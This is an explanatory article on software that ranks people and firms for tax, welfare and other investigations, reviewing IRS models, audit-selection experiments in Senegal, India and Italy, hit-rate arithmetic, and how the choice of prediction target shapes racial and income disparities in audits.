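# AI Systems That Choose Whom Humans Investigate, and How the Investigated Adapt

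## What does it mean for an AI system to choose whom people investigate?

A selection system is software that ranks or flags people, firms, contracts or posts so that humans can decide which to examine. Public bodies and companies use such systems because they nearly always have more cases than they can investigate. Officials once chose cases by hand, using rules of thumb, tip-offs or a lottery. In many places they still do, but statistical models now do much of the selection. The choice determines which wrongdoing comes to light and which people have to go through an investigation. Over time, those people also learn what draws attention and adapt, some by complying and others by hiding better.

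Most of the evidence comes from four settings. Tax authorities score returns and pass the riskiest to auditors. Welfare agencies score claimants on how likely they are to be receiving money they are not entitled to, and an official then asks for documents or visits the home. In public procurement, auditors search tenders and contracts for signs of collusion or favouritism and pick some to examine closely. Online platforms run classifiers over posts and accounts and send a fraction to human moderators. In all four, the software produces a flag, which marks a case for examination but does not establish wrongdoing.

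### The selection cycle

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) runs an unusually well-documented system of this kind. Much of what follows about its models comes from *The IRS Could Leverage Examination Results in Artificial Intelligence Examination Case Selection* (2025), an audit by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), the IRS's independent watchdog.

The cycle starts with deciding which population a model will cover. One IRS model covers corporations with assets between $10 million and $250 million. Another covers large partnerships, of which the agency counted 1,617 potential cases for tax year 2021. That decision is already a choice about whom to investigate, since a model cannot flag anyone outside its population.

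The agency then assembles data on each case in the population. For tax, the data are mainly the lines of the return and its attached schedules. A welfare agency might have a claimant's payment history and household details, a procurement auditor might have the bids and the bidders' names, and a platform might have the text of a post and the record of the account that posted it.

A model turns the data into a score, and two common types are supervised and unsupervised models. A supervised model learns from past cases with recorded outcomes. The IRS has scored individual returns this way since 1969 with a formula called the Discriminant Index Function. The formula depends on audits from the National Research Program, which are designed to give a statistically valid picture of how well taxpayers comply. TIGTA classes the formula as supervised learning, though IRS management does not regard it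 as AI. An unsupervised model looks for structure in data without recorded outcomes. The corporate model, which is unsupervised, estimates what each line of a return should be, given the other lines, and compares the estimate with what the company reported. The bigger the gap, the higher the risk score. A large gap shows that a return is unusual, but an honest company with an odd year can produce one as easily as one that is cheating.

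The cut-off for investigation usually depends mostly on how many investigators an agency has, rather than on a fixed level of suspicion. IRS staff receive returns scored by the 1969 formula in descending order of score. For corporations, human classifiers review the model's output, and the returns they rate as high risk go to field offices as those offices have room for them. Of the 1,617 potential large partnerships, 82 that the model had identified as high risk were under examination by April 2024, about 5 percent. A return with the same score may be audited in a well-staffed year but not in a year when staff are short.

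A person then investigates. For individual returns that the 1969 formula has already selected, a newer model forwards the three issues it rates as most suspect, and the examiner may drop any of them or add others. With the corporate model, the human classifiers who review its output never see the scores, so they cannot rely on them when judging a return. It is not obvious which arrangement is better. Human classification also has a weakness, as IRS managers told TIGTA that different employees reached different results when given the same pool of returns.

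When an investigation ends, the investigator records the outcome. For example, an IRS examiner lists each adjustment by issue and amount, or closes the case with no change to the tax owed. That record can then go back into the model as training data.

In practice the last step is slow and sometimes missing. The earliest examinations of individual returns for tax year 2021 would have begun in October 2022, and the issue-picking model made its final run in February 2023, so only audits that opened and closed within those few months could have informed that run. Examinations of large businesses that closed in fiscal year 2023 had taken more than a year on average. TIGTA found that the newer models learned from current returns and did not always use audit results. It recommended that the IRS feed the results back, and the IRS agreed, subject to staffing. Retraining is also difficult because the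 agency learns the truth only about the cases it chose to investigate, a problem statisticians call selective labels.

### Selecting, investigating and deciding

Selecting, investigating and deciding are separate acts that are easily confused. Selecting a case means choosing it for examination, investigating it means finding out what happened, and deciding it means attaching a consequence, such as a tax bill, a stopped benefit, a cancelled contract or a deleted post. A system that only selects cases leaves people to investigate and decide them, and defenders of these systems often base their argument on that division.

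At the IRS, the typical compliance or fraud model gives a risk score or a recommendation, and an official decides whether to pursue it, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. But GAO also found two fraud-detection systems that act without human review. One decides whether to give relief to taxpayers whose accounts the IRS had flagged as at risk of identity theft. The other pauses a refund when a return shows signs of possible identity theft, and an employee then reviews the risk factors and decides whether to pay.

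The paused refund shows how a flag can cost somebody money before any human has formed a view. Even an honest taxpayer has to wait, and that taxpayer may be the person whose identity the agency is trying to protect. When no payment is paused, the investigation itself is still a burden. People under audit dig out old records and pay accountants. A benefit claimant may have to let an official into the home and answer questions about who sleeps there. If investigators find nothing, these people don't get back the time, money or privacy they lost, and the agency has used staff time too.

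Tax authorities track the problem with the no-change rate, the share of audits that end with no change to the tax owed. An earlier TIGTA review found that nearly half of the corporate returns that an older IRS scoring model had selected, and that examiners closed between fiscal years 2015 and 2018, ended with no change. A no-change audit costs money and brings the treasury nothing, but it does not prove that the taxpayer was honest. An examiner can miss things, especially in a partnership whose income passes through several tiers of other partnerships.

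### What the numbers mean

The hit rate is the share of investigations that find wrongdoing or error. A false positive is a flagged case in which there was nothing to find. How the two relate depends heavily on the base rate, which is how common wrongdoing is to begin with.

Suppose 100,000 people claim a benefit and 2,000 of them are claiming wrongly, through fraud or by mistake. The agency has enough staff for 5,000 investigations. Its selection system flags 5,000 people, 800 of whom are claiming wrongly. Assume that an investigation always correctly determines whether a person is claiming wrongly.

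| | Claiming wrongly | Claiming correctly | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged and investigated | 800 | 4,200 | 5,000 |
| Not flagged | 1,200 | 93,800 | 95,000 |
| Total | 2,000 | 98,000 | 100,000 |

The hit rate is 800 out of 5,000, or 16 percent. If the agency had picked 5,000 people at random, it could have expected to find about 100 wrong claims, a hit rate of 2 percent. The system is therefore eight times better than chance. But the agency still investigates 4,200 people who did nothing wrong, more than five for every wrong claim it finds, and misses 1,200 wrong claims.

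The system does not get there by being careless with honest claimants. It leaves alone 93,800 of the 98,000, nearly 96 percent. But honest claimants outnumber the others by 49 to 1, so a small rate of error among them produces a large number of people. In symbols, let *b* be the base rate, *d* the share of wrong claims that the system flags and *f* the share of correct claims that it flags. Then

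hit rate = *bd* / (*bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*).

With *b* = 0.02, *d* = 0.4 and *f* at about 0.043, the hit rate is 16 percent. If the same system, with the same *d* and *f*, is used on a population in which a tenth of claims are wrong, the hit rate rises to about 51 percent. The hit rate a vendor quotes from one agency is therefore a poor guide to what another agency can expect.

Overall accuracy is an even worse guide. The system classifies 94,600 of the 100,000 claimants correctly, but software that never flagged anyone would classify 98,000 correctly.

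A real agency would see only the top row of the table, the 800 and the 4,200. It could not tell directly whether the bottom row held 200 wrong claims, 1,200 or 10,000. To estimate that number it needs random audits, which look wasteful to anyone who judges the programme by its hit rate.

Hit rate also ignores how much each case is worth. Yield measures the money or the number of violations that investigations uncover, and it can rise while hit rate falls. The IRS has piloted a machine-learning model to choose which individual returns to audit. The pilot indicated that the model would bring in more tax per hour of examination but also produce more no-change audits, which leave the tax owed unchanged. A model can do both by favoring returns where a large sum may be owed, even if more of those audits find nothing. By May 2025, managers had not decided whether to deploy it. Statistics alone could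 not settle the decision, because managers also had to judge how many fruitless audits of compliant people an extra dollar of tax justifies.

Neither measure captures deterrence, the wrongdoing that people avoid because they might be caught. The IRS puts this first. Under its official policy, the primary aim in selecting returns is to promote voluntary compliance, and staff should pick enough returns from every class of taxpayer as well as the ones most likely to contain substantial error. Deterrence can even make a good programme look bad. Suppose that fear of investigation cuts the wrong claims in the example from 2,000 to 500, while *d* and *f* stay the same. The hit rate falls from 16 percent to between 4 and 5 percent. It could fall just as far if the number of wrong claims held steady but the people making them had learned how to avoid being flagged, so the agency could not tell from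 the hit rate alone whether it was deterring wrong claims or missing them.

### How widely agencies use such systems

According to GAO's review, the IRS had 126 active AI use cases in June 2025, up from the 10 it had reported in August 2022. GAO uses "use case" to mean an application of AI to a particular business need.

The comparison overstates the growth because the figure of 10 comes from a public list, while the 126 comes from an internal inventory that includes 65 uses the IRS treats as sensitive or as exempt research. At least 43 uses began before August 2022 but did not appear in the internal inventory until 2023 or later, so actual growth was probably closer to threefold than twelvefold. The counting rules also changed. Federal guidance required agencies to count every regression model in 2023 but dropped that requirement in 2024. Public lists alone show a smaller rise, from 49 uses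 to 61 in a year, according to FedScoop. Still, the number of uses is clearly growing. *IRS's AI risk management needs to be improved* (Cohn, 2026) reports that the agency had hundreds of uses by September 2026, some of them without a completed risk assessment.

"Active" also covers uses that the IRS listed as still in development, which made up 77 of the 126, or 61 percent. Most of the 126, such as chatbots, meeting summaries and tools for rewriting old computer code, do not select anyone for investigation. The most relevant category, tax compliance and fraud detection, had 43 uses, of which 18 were in operation. A few selection systems are in other categories, including two that monitor IRS employees for suspicious activity on the agency's computers and flag it for officials to review.

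As the inventory grew, the IRS lost about 20 percent of its staff in 2025 according to GAO's *Inside the IRS's Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), or 25 percent according to TIGTA's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2025). *Tax chief pushes 'AI-first IRS' to get more out of agency's workforce* (Heckman, 2026) reports that more than 4,000 hires in 2026 left the headcount mostly unchanged. Enforcement and collection staff fell by 27 percent, and revenue from audits dropped 35 percent in fiscal year 2025, according to TIGTA figures in NPR's *The IRS slashed its staff. One result?* (2026). These figures don't show how much of the revenue drop came from the staff losses, though fewer auditors would be expected to bring in less money.

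TIGTA (2025) reported that Treasury leaders expect AI to make up some of the loss. That makes the score more important. If the benefit agency in the example lost a quarter of its investigators, it could examine 3,750 people instead of 5,000, and the software's ranking would determine which 1,250 it dropped. Each investigation of an honest claimant would also use a larger share of the agency's remaining capacity.

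Software cannot fully replace the missing auditors, because the models depend on them. IRS officials told GAO that fewer audits will mean less data on audit outcomes, perhaps too little to train new models reliably or to retrain old ones when changes in tax law affect how people behave. One official said the agency might never deploy a model it had for ranking returns for audit, because the programme it was meant for might no longer have the staff to carry out the audits.

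## Do AI-selected audits find more than audits chosen by officials?

On the evidence so far, AI-selected audits do not reliably find more than audits chosen by officials. In a field experiment in Senegal, audits selected by a risk score detected about half as much tax evasion as audits that inspectors picked themselves. In an Indian state, a model was good at spotting fictitious firms, but acting on its flags did not clearly improve enforcement. Economists working with Italian data estimate large gains, but from a simulation, with no extra audits carried out.

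Even so, 80 percent of tax authorities in a survey had deployed AI-based processes by the end of 2025 or were close to doing so, according to the International Growth Centre's *Intelligent taxation and AI*.

Tax law, staffing and taxpayers' behaviour change from year to year, so comparing hit rates before and after a new system arrives would not settle the question. A fairer test, which Senegal's tax authority agreed to, runs both selection methods in the same year with the same inspectors.

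### Senegal: half the audits from a formula

Until 2017, Senegalese tax inspectors chose every audit at their own discretion. They had rules of thumb, such as leaving out firms with low turnover or a recent audit, but no formula. From 2018, the tax authority let a team of economists use a risk score to choose about half of the planned audits in participating tax offices.

Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues (2022), in *How to target enforcement at scale*, explain how they built it. They combined firms' tax declarations with customs records, government payments to firms and, later, reports from trading partners. They then looked for two kinds of warning sign. A discrepancy is a conflict between sources, as when a firm declares fewer sales than its customers' records imply. An anomaly is a gap between a firm and its peers, such as an unusually low profit margin. Discrepancies counted for more,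 because an anomaly might only reflect a bad year or poor management. In symbols,

score = Σₜ *a*ₜ Σₖ *w*ₖ*v*ₖₜ,

where *v*ₖₜ is the severity of warning sign *k* in year *t*, *w*ₖ is the weight of that sign, and *a*ₜ is slightly larger for recent years. The sum covers four years.

The economists set the weights by judgment. They avoided machine learning because they wanted inspectors to understand the score, and because the authority had few digitised audit results to train a model on. In an early trial, a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, predicted past evasion about as well as the simpler indicators. The experiment therefore tests selecting audits by data, and only indirectly tests AI.

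Bachas, Brockmeyer and Sarr (2018) registered the design in *Audit Selection Under Weak Fiscal Capacity*. The first year's programme had 317 full audits, in which a team visits the firm, and 798 short audits, which one inspector does from the office. Inspectors chose their firms first, without seeing the scores. The economists then took an equal number of firms from the top of the score ranking in each tax office, and chose another 202 short audits at random. Only 16 of the full audits and 33 of the short ones were on both the inspectors' list and the score-based list.

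*Algorithms and Bureaucrats* (Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues, 2025) found that inspectors were 17 percentage points less likely to carry out an audit selected by the score than one from their own list. The score-selected audits detected 47 percent less evasion and were less cost-effective. Brockmeyer had reported in an earlier abstract that these audits were faster and took less manpower, so presumably the savings in staff time did not make up for the smaller amount of evasion detected.

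The score did not reduce corruption either. It might have done so by limiting inspectors' power to choose targets, which lets them threaten one firm with an audit and spare another. But the same inspectors still carried out the audits and could still bargain with a firm over what they found.

Older versions of the study give very different numbers. In January 2022, using partial data and counting only audits that inspectors had started, Bachas and colleagues found no significant difference in the amounts detected. In September 2025, they reported a gap of 89 percent in those amounts and 18 points in how often audits took place. By early 2026, the figures were 47 percent and 17 points, which also appear in Brockmeyer, Bachas and colleagues (2026), *Reproducibility package for Algorithms And Bureaucrats*.

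None of the abstracts explains the drop from 89 to 47, which came around the time World Bank reviewers were checking the paper's code. In a review that shares the paper's title, Reyes Retana and Smith (2026) reported that they reproduced every exhibit in the main text on the third submission. That is good evidence that the current results follow from the team's data and code, though it does not show that every choice in the analysis was right. Audit yields are very uneven, with many zeros and a few huge sums, so correcting some records or measuring the money differently can change a percentage a lot. The inspectors did better in both versions, but the size of their lead is still uncertain.

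Some of that lead probably came from the size of the firms. In the 2022 data, firms chosen by inspectors declared 53 percent more turnover on average than those chosen by the score. Audits found similar evasion as a share of turnover in both groups, which amounts to more money at a bigger firm. The score tended to select smaller firms because it treated low declared turnover as a sign of risk. A model that predicted the amount evaded directly might have done better, but in the economists' simulation, even machine learning would have raised detected evasion only moderately.

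It is harder to tell why inspectors skipped so many of the score's cases. Their spreadsheets marked these cases as "New methods", so they knew which ones they had not chosen. The International Growth Centre treats this as a failure of implementation, but an inspector who ignores a case may be resisting the software or may know that the firm is not worth a visit. In the early results, inspectors were clearly reluctant to start the score's full audits, which can occupy a team for months, but they were almost as willing to start its short audits as their own. This suggests that the cause was not a general dislike of the software, which would have affected both kinds of audit.

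Explaining the flags did not help much either. For some short audits, the economists gave inspectors the three main warning signs, with or without the firm's data in a readable spreadsheet. In the 2022 results, this information made inspectors more likely to start an audit but did not significantly increase how much they found.

### India: accurate flags, little extra enforcement

The Indian study used a more capable model and targeted only fictitious firms, which register for tax and issue invoices for goods they never sell. Real firms then use the invoices to claim deductions. In *Using Machine Learning to Catch Bogus Firms*, Mahajan, Mittal and colleagues (2024) trained a model on several years of tax returns from an Indian state and used it to pick firms for field inspection. The model identified fictitious firms accurately in both simulations and field inspections.

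The economists had also withheld a random group of firms from inspection. When they compared the two groups, they found that inspections had not significantly increased the number of fraudulent registrations officials cancelled or the amount of tax they recovered.

Both findings can be true because they measure different things. In an invented example, inspectors visit 100 flagged firms and find that 60 do not exist, a hit rate of 60 percent. If officials then cancel 50 registrations in that group but would have cancelled 48 without the visits, the inspections led to only two more cancellations. A result that is not statistically significant does not rule out a modest benefit, but it gives a tax department little reason to expect a large one.

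Mahajan and colleagues blame selection bias and friction inside the tax department. The bias starts with the training data, which can only show fraud that officials have already caught. *Who's bogus*, an earlier study of Delhi's tax returns, had the same problem, because a firm that nobody had caught could be either honest or fictitious. Officials knew 538 of the roughly 300,000 firms in its data to be fraudulent. A model trained on such cases may mostly lead inspectors to the kinds of firm the department would catch anyway. The International Growth Centre adds that the models learn from proxies that do not match the violations officials can legally act on.

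After an inspector finds an empty office, officials still have to cancel the firm's registration and collect any money owed. The International Growth Centre reports that awkward procedures and a lack of resources limited this follow-up. Tax is also hard to recover from fictitious firms because they may own almost nothing. Ecuador's tax authority instead pursued the firms that had bought the false deductions, and those firms paid back $20.6 million within three months.

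*Is Model Accuracy Enough* (Barwahwala, Mahajan and colleagues, 2024), another version of the Indian study, warns against judging such a model by its test results alone. The project would have looked like a success if the economists had looked only at the model's accuracy.

### Italy: estimating what other audits would have found

*Refining public policies with machine learning*, by Battaglini, Guiso and colleagues, gives the most optimistic estimate. It uses about 19 million returns from Italian sole proprietors and the results of 257,701 audits. Italian tax offices audit only about 2 percent of these returns, so the selective-labels problem is severe.

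The economists trained a random forest on four-fifths of the audited taxpayers and tested it on the rest. The model used about 250 variables, including turnover, costs, sector and location. It predicted evasion on individual returns poorly, explaining about 13 percent of the variation in detected evasion, but its predictions were close on average. Returns it ranked low contained little evasion as a group, which is enough to improve selection.

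The economists first removed the lowest-ranked audits from each office's list. The results of these audits were known, because auditors had already examined the returns. Dropping the bottom tenth would have lost only 3.1 percent of the evasion detected. When the economists ranked audits by the money they expected to recover, the bottom 9 percent brought in less than their cost of about €1,700 each. Four-fifths of those recovered nothing.

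To estimate what better audits would have found, the economists used audits that were done late. Italian law gives an office five years to audit a return, and an office sometimes passes over a return for three years and audits it in the fourth or fifth. The return was available all along and its contents did not change, so the late audit shows what an earlier one would probably have found. The economists replaced the bottom tenth of early audits with the late audits that the model ranked highest in the same office. They also tried a more cautious replacement and a more speculative one.

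| What replaces the lowest-ranked tenth of audits | Change in detected evasion | Change in recovered evasion |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −3.1% | −2.8% |
| Audits of average value | +6.5% | +7.4% |
| Highest-ranked returns that offices audited later | +39% | +29% |
| Highest-ranked returns of all, including those never audited | +83% | +65% |

The 39 and 29 percent in the third row come from two different ways of ranking returns, so an office could not achieve both. Ranking returns by the evasion an audit is likely to detect raises detected evasion by 39 percent and recovered evasion by 10 percent. Ranking them by the evasion likely to be recovered raises recovered evasion by 29 percent and detected evasion by 8 percent. The results differ because about 7 percent of audited taxpayers appeal and another 37 percent neither appeal nor pay on time.

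The method assumes that late audits are a fair guide to what offices could have found earlier. This would be wrong if, for instance, an office held off auditing a return until it received a tip-off. Battaglini and colleagues think deliberate delay is unlikely, since an office that puts off auditing a suspicious return may miss the deadline or see the business go bankrupt. They also found that early and late audits with the same predicted evasion detected similar amounts. This supports the assumption but doesn't rule out that officials had private reasons for picking particular late cases.

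A bigger limitation is that officials had chosen all the late audits too, and the model only reordered cases they already thought worth examining. Officials eventually carried out those audits anyway, so doing them earlier would not by itself produce 39 percent more over the full five years. The gain carries over only if the much larger pool of unaudited returns contains similar cases that the model can find. The 83 percent estimate assumes that it does, and that the model's predictions for those returns are accurate, which is why Battaglini and colleagues call it speculative.

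The cautious estimate of 6.5 percent requires less of the model, which only has to identify weak audits. It assumes that an office can replace a few of them with cases as good as its average audit. That is plausible when an office has only enough staff to examine one return in fifty.

Part of the 39 percent gain also comes from changing who gets audited. The gain falls to 18 percent if each replacement has to come from the same income group as the return it replaces, or if it has to come from the same business sector instead. An agency may want to accept the smaller gain for fairness, and because taxpayers in groups it rarely audits may grow less careful. More complex modelling accounts for less of the improvement, since ordinary linear regression gives a gain of 31 percent.

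The simulation also assumes that an auditor would find the same evasion no matter who chose the case. In Senegal, inspectors often did not start cases they had not chosen themselves.

### The IRS: no comparison with the old methods

The IRS has used some of its models for years, but it cannot show whether they work better than the methods they replaced. In its May 2025 audit, TIGTA found that the agency had no adequate process for checking this. The division that audits large businesses had deployed its corporate model in March 2021 but still had no specific data on the results of the audits it selected. Model-selected audits of large partnerships had not yet closed.

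Before deployment, the agency had piloted its models for individual returns with random samples and controls, and had tested other models on old audit results. Old results exist only for cases that officials chose to audit (the "selective labels" problem), so they provide little information about cases that officials used to overlook.

The no-change rate, the share of audits that find nothing, is a poor substitute for a proper comparison. In February 2024 the IRS commissioner told Congress that the agency's AI could reduce no-change audits, but the pilot for choosing individual returns produced more of them. The rate is also misleading for recent years, because audits that find nothing tend to close sooner. If an agency introduces a model and checks after a year, the no-change rate will be higher than the final one, however good the model is.

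The clearest benefit IRS managers could identify came from freeing up staff, not from finding better cases. A model that picks out suspect issues on individual returns took over work that employees used to do by hand, and the agency moved 14 of them to carrying out audits. Managers estimated that this could add about $26.1 million a year in tax assessments. To provide that benefit, the model only has to pick out issues about as well as the employees did.

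### When algorithms help

In Senegal, whether the score or the inspectors chose better audits depended heavily on the data available on each firm. In the early results, Bachas and colleagues found that audits chosen by the score were more likely to uncover evasion at firms with customs records or treasury payments to check against, while inspectors' choices did better at firms without such records. Only about 28 percent of taxpayers had any third-party data. A formula can catch a firm whose declared sales contradict its customs forms, but it has little data to use when a shop sells for cash and files one kind of tax return. An inspector who knows the trade may have a better idea of what that shop earns.

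Algorithms are better suited to some tasks than to finding tax evasion. In *Discretion versus algorithms*, Knebelmann, Pouliquen and Sarr (2026) compared property tax valuations made by officials and by algorithms in Dakar, Senegal, using professional assessors' valuations as the benchmark. The algorithms were significantly more accurate and distributed the tax more fairly, both between owners of similar properties and between owners of cheap and expensive ones. One reason is probably that buildings are easy to see, while firms that evade tax try to keep the evidence out of the data.

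Customs may be another promising setting. According to the International Growth Centre, results from Paraguay suggest that a risk algorithm can raise the hit rate of inspections from 18 to 73 percent while cutting the number of full inspections by around 70 percent. Customs officers would then find about 22 frauds in 30 inspections, instead of 18 in 100. Since this is only a small rise in the number of frauds found, most of the benefit goes to the importers of the other 70 shipments, who no longer have to wait for an inspector.

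Even well-chosen cases can be assigned to the wrong analysts. Ferreira and Cermeño León (2026) ran an experiment at Peru's environmental enforcement agency in which either managers or an algorithm assigned cases to analysts. With the algorithm, the share of cases finished on time fell by 5 percentage points. Managers had been giving complex cases to experienced analysts, and the algorithm did not match them this way.

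The score may have been at a similar disadvantage in Senegal. Inspectors carried out the short audits they had chosen themselves, and they may have picked firms they knew how to audit. A computer assigned the score's short audits at random among the inspectors in each office. Some of the difference in results may therefore come from who did the audit, which an agency could fix without changing the score. In Peru, giving analysts a suggested completion date raised timely completion by about 4 points, almost as much as the algorithm had lowered it.

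## How does the choice of target decide who gets audited?

Before an agency can train a model, someone has to decide what it should predict. For a tax authority, the target could be whether a return contains any error, how much the taxpayer wrongly claimed in credits, the total unpaid tax, or how much an audit would bring in per hour of work. These targets lead auditors to different people. In the United States, the IRS has audited Black taxpayers at roughly three to five times the rate of everyone else, although its models have no data on race. Much of the gap seems to come from a decision to look for wrongly claimed credits.

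### Three taxpayers and four targets

The three taxpayers in the table are invented. An aunt claims a credit for a nephew who may not live with her for enough of the year. A plumber claims the same credit and may be leaving cash jobs off his return. An investor may have deducted too large a loss from a partnership. Unpaid tax here includes any credit the taxpayer should not have received.

| | Aunt | Plumber | Investor |
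|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of an error | 90% | 60% | 30% |
| Unpaid tax if there is an error | $3,000 | $15,000 | $60,000 |
| Part of that from credits | $3,000 | $3,000 | $0 |
| Expected wrongly claimed credits | $2,700 | $1,800 | $0 |
| Expected unpaid tax | $2,700 | $9,000 | $18,000 |
| Hours needed for an audit | 0.5 | 8 | 60 |
| Expected unpaid tax per hour | $5,400 | $1,125 | $300 |

An agency that targets any error will audit the aunt first and the investor last. If it targets total unpaid tax, the order reverses. If it targets credits or tax per hour, the aunt is first again. The facts about each taxpayer are the same under every target, so making the model more accurate would not determine which order is right.

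If people like the aunt and people like the investor tend to differ in income, race or age, the choice of target also shifts audits between income, racial or age groups, even if the model has no data on who belongs to which group.

### Predicting whether tax is owed, or how much

Black, Elzayn and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity*, tested how the choice of target affects people on different incomes. Random IRS audits had shown that top earners were the most likely to underpay and underpaid the most on average. Yet in 2014 the IRS audited the lowest earners at a higher rate than any other group except people earning nearly $1 million.

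They trained models on random audits from 2010 to 2014, which avoids the selective-labels problem. Classification models predicted the probability that a taxpayer had underpaid by more than $200, while regression models predicted the amount underpaid. Each model then selected the 0.644 percent of taxpayers with the highest predictions, about the share the IRS was auditing at the time.

| Model | What it predicts | Tax detected per year | No-change rate | Cost of examiners' time |
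|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model, similar to the traditional IRS approach | Whether tax is owed | $6.1 billion | 12.8% | $0.21 billion |
| Random forest | Whether tax is owed | $3.1 billion | 3.5% | $0.08 billion |
| Random forest | How much is owed | $10.2 billion | 23.3% | $0.50 billion |

The random forest that predicted whether tax was owed was rarely wrong, but it chose nobody from the top fifth of incomes, only people on low-to-middle and middle incomes. Errors on their returns are easier to predict, and a classifier ranks the most predictable cases highest. It therefore detected only half as much tax as the cruder linear model. When the random forest predicted amounts instead, audits shifted sharply to high earners and detected tax more than tripled. However, nearly a quarter of these audits found nothing, and examiners' time cost about six times as much.

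Black and colleagues also tried correcting the classifier without changing its target, but none of the corrections worked as well as changing the target. Standard fairness methods, which push a model towards treating each income group equally by some measure, reduced detected tax, in one case to about $0.5 billion, and still left the highest earners with too few audits. A simple rule that audit rates must not fall as income rises reduced detected tax only slightly, but the model met it by giving everyone except the lowest-earning 30% the same rate.

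### Which kind of unpaid tax?

An agency must also choose which kinds of underpayment count. This matters especially for the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), which supplements the earnings of low- and middle-income workers. The credit is refundable, so the IRS pays out any part that exceeds the tax a claimant owes. Claimants can underpay by claiming a child who doesn't meet the rules or by hiding income.

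Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, studied how these choices affect Black taxpayers. Their data covered about 148 million returns for tax year 2014, some 780,000 ordinary audits of those returns, and nearly 72,000 random audits from 2010 to 2014.

The IRS does not record race, so they estimated it from each taxpayer's first name, surname and neighbourhood. Mortgage and census records show how common a name is in each racial group and who lives in each small area. Bayes' rule combines these clues:

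P(Black | names, place) ∝ P(first name | Black) × P(surname | Black) × P(place | Black) × P(Black),

where ∝ means "is proportional to". The same calculation for non-Black taxpayers gives the scale, so that the two probabilities add up to one. The formula assumes that the three clues are independent within each group, which is not strictly true. However, using neighbourhood alone gave similar results.

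To get from probabilities to audit rates, Elzayn and colleagues used two methods. Let *b*ᵢ be the probability that taxpayer *i* is Black, and let *Y*ᵢ be 1 if the IRS audited that taxpayer and 0 otherwise. The first method splits each person between the groups, so that someone with *b*ᵢ = 0.7 counts as 0.7 of a Black taxpayer and 0.3 of a non-Black one:

Black audit rate = Σ*b*ᵢ*Y*ᵢ / Σ*b*ᵢ, and non-Black audit rate = Σ(1 − *b*ᵢ)*Y*ᵢ / Σ(1 − *b*ᵢ).

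The first method understates the gap if Black taxpayers face more audits than non-Black taxpayers with the same *b*. The second method fits a straight line to audits against *b* and takes the difference between the line's values at 0 and 1. It overstates the gap if people of the same race face more audits when their *b* is higher, perhaps because names and neighbourhoods are also related to income. When both conditions hold, the true gap lies between the two estimates. The team matched about 2.5 million taxpayers to North Carolina voter records, in which voters had stated their own race, and found that both conditions held.

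The first method gave IRS audit rates of 1.24 percent for Black taxpayers and 0.43 percent for others, a ratio of 2.9. The second gave a ratio of 4.7. Results for other years between 2010 and 2018 were similar.

EITC claimants of every race face more audits than other taxpayers, and Black taxpayers are more likely to claim the credit. That explains only part of the racial gap in audit rates, because the IRS also audited Black claimants at 2.9 to 4.4 times the rate of other claimants. This difference among claimants accounts for 70 to 73 percent of the overall gap in the study's main breakdown, and for 32 to 83 percent in other breakdowns.

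Deliberate discrimination is an unlikely explanation, because race is not an input to the Dependent Database, the automated IRS programme that selected about three-quarters of the audited EITC returns. The programme uses rules and risk scores to check whether people qualify for credits. Black claimants also faced higher audit rates than non-Black claimants who had underpaid by similar amounts, so differences in underpayment don't fully explain the gap.

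### Reversing the gap

To test how the target affects who gets audited, Elzayn and colleagues used random audits of EITC claimants, whose underpayments were already known. They ranked these returns in different ways and selected the top 1.45 percent, matching the actual audit rate for claimants. Some rankings used the audit results, which an agency would not have when choosing whom to audit. Others used a random forest's predictions from data available before an audit. The table shows audit rates from the first, more cautious method of estimating the gap.

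| How returns are selected | Black claimants audited | Non-Black claimants audited |
|---|---|---|
| Actual IRS selection, 2014 | 3.00% | 1.04% |
| Predicted credit overclaims | 2.84% | 1.09% |
| True credit overclaims | 2.31% | 1.23% |
| Predicted total unpaid tax | 0.45% | 1.71% |
| True total unpaid tax | 0.74% | 1.63% |

In the simulation, targeting credits produces nearly the same gap in audit rates as the real one, while the gap reverses when the target is total unpaid tax. The IRS keeps the details of its selection confidential, so the simulation cannot show exactly how its software works. But the close match makes it likely that the focus on credits is a major cause of the gap.

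The reversal comes from the kinds of mistakes people make. In random audits, auditors disallowed at least one dependant on about 27 percent of Black claimants' returns and 16 percent of other claimants'. One likely reason is that the rules favour married couples. A stepparent can claim a stepchild, but someone living with an unmarried partner often cannot claim the partner's child, even when helping to support that child. Black Americans are less likely to be married, so a larger share of them face this problem.

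The largest amounts of unpaid tax usually come from claimants who run a business and hide much of its income. Non-Black claimants were about four times as likely as Black claimants to be among the 1 percent hiding the most. A model based only on credits underweights these cases, because the maximum credit limits how much a claimant can overclaim but not how much income they can hide.

Neither target gives the two groups equal audit rates. If the agency selected people by predicted total unpaid tax, it would audit non-Black claimants at nearly four times the rate of Black claimants. Whether that is fairer depends on whether an agency should audit people in proportion to what they owe. Under both targets, the gap is also larger with predictions than it would be with perfect knowledge. When the target is credits, missing data may partly explain this, because the birth records of children claimed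 by Black taxpayers more often lack information about the father.

### The case for targeting credits

The IRS has practical reasons to look for wrongly claimed credits. It can check most of them by post, asking for documents such as proof of where a child lives. In the data Elzayn and colleagues used, auditing an EITC claimant cost $369.70 on average if the claimant had substantial business income, and $23.09 otherwise.

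Selecting audits by predicted total unpaid tax instead of predicted credit overclaims would raise the share of audited claimants with substantial business income from 3 to 93 percent. The average audit would then cost about $345 instead of $33 and find $10,164 in underpayment instead of $5,952. The extra $312 per audit would find about $4,200 more, so it is well worth spending if the agency has the money.

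The comparison can reverse when the budget is fixed. The same figures imply that credit audits find about $178 for each dollar of cost, against $29 for audits aimed at total unpaid tax. The $178 is probably too high, because it divides the findings of a thorough random audit by the cost of a quick postal check. Still, Black and colleagues found a similar tendency towards cheap cases. When they set a budget of $125 million and ranked returns by their models' predicted gain per dollar, nearly all the audits went to people on low incomes.

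*A Welfare Analysis of Tax Audits Across the Income Distribution* (Boning, Hendren and colleagues, 2025) found the opposite pattern in its estimates of actual returns. An extra dollar spent auditing people above the 90th income percentile yields more than $12, compared with $5 for people below the median. The study used internal accounts and enforcement logs, while Black and colleagues counted only examiners' time as a cost. The results suggest that even a target of yield per dollar can favour different groups, depending on how an agency measures yield and cost.

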